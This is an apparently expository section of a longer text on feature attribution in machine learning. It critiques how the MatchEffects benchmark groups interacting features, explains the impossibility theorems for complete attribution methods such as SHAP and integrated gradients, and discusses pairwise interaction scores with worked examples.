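### What MatchEffects can no longer see

SHAP's errors must come from approximation, not from the way it divides interactions. If a model is a sum of groups with no features in common, the exact Shapley values within each group add up to that group's contribution minus its average. Carmichael and Scheirer add the average back, so an exact calculation would have no error on any model in the benchmark, whatever interactions the groups contained. Approximation also explains why the errors can grow with interactions, because interactions prevent SHAP's regression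 from fitting the model's outputs exactly.

One of the formulas illustrates the problem:

$$x_1 + e^{x_4} + \log(x_1 x_4) + \frac{x_4}{x_1}.$$

Carmichael and Scheirer report an average cosine distance of 0.492 for SHAP on this formula as an example of a poorly explained interaction. However, MatchEffects puts both features in one group and compares only their total, which SHAP's scores are constructed to match. The error more likely comes from the average that the researchers add back than from the interaction. That average is unstable because $x_4 / x_1$ becomes very large when $x_1$ is close to zero.

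As interactions link more features, the groups merge. The three interactions in the model $x_1 x_2 + x_2 x_3 + x_3 x_4$ form a chain, so MatchEffects puts all four features in one group. The test then compares only the sum of the scores with the prediction, so it checks only completeness.

A small number of interactions can link all the features. An image with 784 pixels has 306,936 possible pairs, and 783 of them can link every pixel. If the pairs are random, a large group begins to form once there are about half as many pairs as features. For random triples, this takes only about a sixth as many triples as features. The synthetic models had up to half as many interactions as active features, so some of the models with the most interactions probably had few comparisons left.

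Carmichael and Scheirer acknowledge that a model with interactions like those of most deep networks would make the evaluation "inconsequential". As a safeguard, they report how closely the features in each part of the model overlap with the features behind each score, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. For SHAP, the overlap was 0.98 on the Boston data, 0.97 on reoffending, 0.66 on loans and 0.50 on digits, where every comparison involved the sum of two pixels.

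This safeguard can miss the problem it is meant to detect. When the model's part covers two features and the score covers one, the overlap is 1/2. A chain of 100 features linked by pairs therefore has the same value as 50 separate pairs, 0.50, even though the chain allows only one comparison and the separate pairs allow 50. Reporting the number of groups along with the number of features would be more informative.

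Evaluators who measure the known answers by removing parts of the input avoid the grouping, but only because this method counts each interaction in full for every part involved, as occlusion does.

### The impossibility theorems

Even if a method divides every prediction exactly according to its stated rule, a user may want to know something the scores cannot reveal, such as whether raising or lowering a feature would help an applicant who has been refused a loan. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that for a sufficiently flexible class of models, the scores of a large family of methods may be no better than random guessing for answering such questions.

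The family includes every method that satisfies completeness and a form of linearity. In a sum of single-feature functions, each feature's score must be the one it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP both qualify. The theorem has two main assumptions:

- The feature can vary within some interval around its current value, and at least part of the baseline data lies outside that interval.
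- The class of models includes functions that behave in any way the user wants to detect inside the interval and are piecewise linear outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size satisfy this for piecewise linear behavior.

The user looks at a feature's score and decides between two hypotheses about the model's behavior near the input, for example "increasing" and "decreasing". Let the sensitivity and specificity be the rates of correct decisions under each hypothesis, in the worst case over the models that fit it. Then, for any rule the user might adopt,

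$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

Ignoring the score and tossing a coin achieves equality.

An example with one feature shows why. Let the input be $x = 1$, the baseline 0 and the interval 0.8 to 1.2. One model is $f(x) = x$. The other rises as $1.5x$ up to $x = 0.8$ and then falls as $2 - x$. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so completeness forces a score of 1 for both. Yet near the input, raising the feature raises the first model's output and lowers the second's. Models that behave identically near the input can also get different scores. A third model could equal $x$ inside the interval but output 4 at the baseline, which would give it a score of −3. The proof builds such a model for any local behavior and any score.

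A linear model avoids this problem because its slope is constant between the baseline and the input. Its two outputs therefore determine the slope everywhere, and the user can recover a feature's weight by dividing its score by its difference from the baseline. For the loan applicant with weights of $(2, -1, 0.5)$ and a baseline of $(1, 4, 2)$, the scores were $(6, 2, 0)$. Dividing the second score by $2 - 4$ gives the correct weight of −1. The third weight cannot be recovered this way, because the third feature equals its baseline value and its score is zero whatever its weight is.

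The proof needs only additive functions with bends, which have no interactions between features. For these models, the score of 1 is the exact contribution. The theorem therefore shows that a correct contribution may carry no information about the slope near the input, not that integrated gradients or SHAP computes contributions incorrectly. The theorem still applies to a method that passes a linear test perfectly, because the test assumes a linear model and the theorem doesn't cover linear models.

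The worst case may be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also consider averages. For functions $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution, they prove that a complete method's score at $x = 1$ has the opposite sign to the slope in at least a quarter of cases. The published conditions are slightly too weak to guarantee this. The result holds if the baseline values average zero, but with $n = 2$ and a single baseline at 0.8, the signs differ in only about 2% of cases.

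They then trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, and tested whether scores could predict the effect of moving a feature by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some tabular tasks, but no method did well on images.

The part of the experiment about raising or lowering a feature is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers predicted that raising a feature would increase the output if its score exceeded some threshold. With a baseline at the mean, a feature's score in a linear model is $w_j$ times the feature's difference from the mean, and that difference is negative for about half the inputs. This rule would therefore do no better than chance on a linear model either, although dividing the score by the difference would make it perfect.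 With a baseline at each feature's minimum, the difference is never negative and the sign is right. This probably explains part of their finding that integrated gradients generally did better with the minimum as its baseline than with the mean. The theorem does not have this weakness, because it covers every rule the user might adopt.

As an alternative, Bilodeau and colleagues suggest changing the input many times and recording the model's output. A user might want to know whether a 5% change in a feature can move the output by more than 1%, in a model whose output never changes faster than its input. For one feature, the researchers' formula gives a 92% chance of detecting such an effect after five evaluations. For ten features together, a chance of over 90% requires about 20,000 evaluations, because the effect may appear only at particular combinations of values.

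### Scoring the interactions themselves

Dividing an interaction among features requires a policy, but a method can also report the interaction as a separate score. Fumagalli and colleagues define the score of a pair as the effect of switching on both features minus the effects of switching on each alone:

$$f(x_i, x_j) - f(x_i, r_j) - f(r_i, x_j) + f(r_i, r_j),$$

with all other features at the baseline. At $(2, 3)$ with a zero baseline, the pair scores 6 for $x_1 x_2$ and 12 for $x_1^2 x_2$, and the individual features score zero. The dispute between (8, 4) and (6, 6) disappears because nothing has to be divided.

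These scores also extend the linear test to check the software on interactions, which a linear predictor does not have. With a fixed baseline, every pair in a linear predictor should score zero, and adding a product $\beta x_i x_j$ should give that pair a score of $\beta(x_i - r_i)(x_j - r_j)$. An evaluator can therefore write down a polynomial and know the correct score of every feature and pair.

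The individual scores can reveal interactions too. Fumagalli and colleagues distinguish a feature's pure effect, which it has alone, from its full effect, which includes every interaction it takes part in. One of their examples is

$$f(x) = 2x_1 + 2x_2 + 2x_3 + x_1 x_2 + x_1 x_2 x_3,$$

with a fourth feature that has no effect. At the point where all four features are 1, the scores from a zero baseline are:

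| Score | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | $x_4$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure effect | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Shapley value | 2.83 | 2.83 | 2.33 | 0 | 8 |
| Full effect (occlusion) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 11 |

Only the Shapley values sum to the prediction of 8. The gap between the pure and full effects shows that the first three features interact. Computing each of these effects takes only two evaluations of the model. When the researchers gave the features a correlation of 0.9 and averaged over matching cases, the pure effect of the unused feature became as high as those of the others.

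One test used a language model that rates film reviews and the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable". The word "but" had a negative pure effect and a positive Shapley value. Its pairs with "bad" and "enjoyable" had strongly positive scores, which makes sense for a word that reverses what came before it. A single score for "but" would have hidden this. However, the correct scores for this sentence are unknown, so the only evidence that these scores are right is that they are plausible.

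The main obstacle to scoring interactions is the number of scores. Every set of features can have an interaction, and $d$ features form $2^d$ sets. Pairs alone require 307,721 evaluations for a single image of 784 pixels, even when the software reuses evaluations. Averaging over 512 background examples, the number used in these experiments, raises this to about 158 million. Stopping at pairs also brings back the need for a policy for dividing interactions. A list of features and pairs has no entry for the interaction $x_1 x_2 x_3$, so a complete method has to divide it among the entries in the list, and different interaction indices use different weights.

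Pair scores for variance can also be nonzero when the model has no interaction, because they include covariances between correlated features. If the features are independent, a pair's score is the variance of the interaction, so it cannot be negative. But for the linear function $x_1 + x_2$, with variances of 1 and a correlation of −0.9, the score is the total variance of 0.2 minus the two separate variances, or −1.8. Fumagalli and colleagues found a negative score for latitude and longitude in a tree-based model of California house prices, and they interpret it as redundancy. The score may therefore reflect the correlation between latitude and longitude that results from California's shape, rather than any interaction in the model.

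The impossibility theorem also applies to interaction scores. The model $x$ and the piecewise model that follows $1.5x$ and then $2 - x$ each have one feature and no interactions, and both get a score of 1. A user needs the whole curve to tell them apart. *STRIDE* (2025) argues for explanations of this kind because a single number hides both the shape of a feature's effect and its interactions. It proposes a way to estimate the components of the functional decomposition without going through every subset of features. The effect of one feature can be plotted as an easily read curve, and the joint effect of two as a surface, but there is no comparable plot for an interaction among five features.

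Dividing the input space can sometimes make such pictures unnecessary. Suppose a yes/no feature determines whether another feature has a weight of 2 or −2. The full model has a strong interaction, but it is linear within the "yes" cases and within the "no" cases. Within each group, methods with the same baseline return the same terms. *GRANITE* (2026) develops a framework for finding regions where feature-based explanations agree. For a deep network with many interactions, these regions may have to be very small. The credit network in the previous section, for example, had nearly as many linear pieces as applicants.
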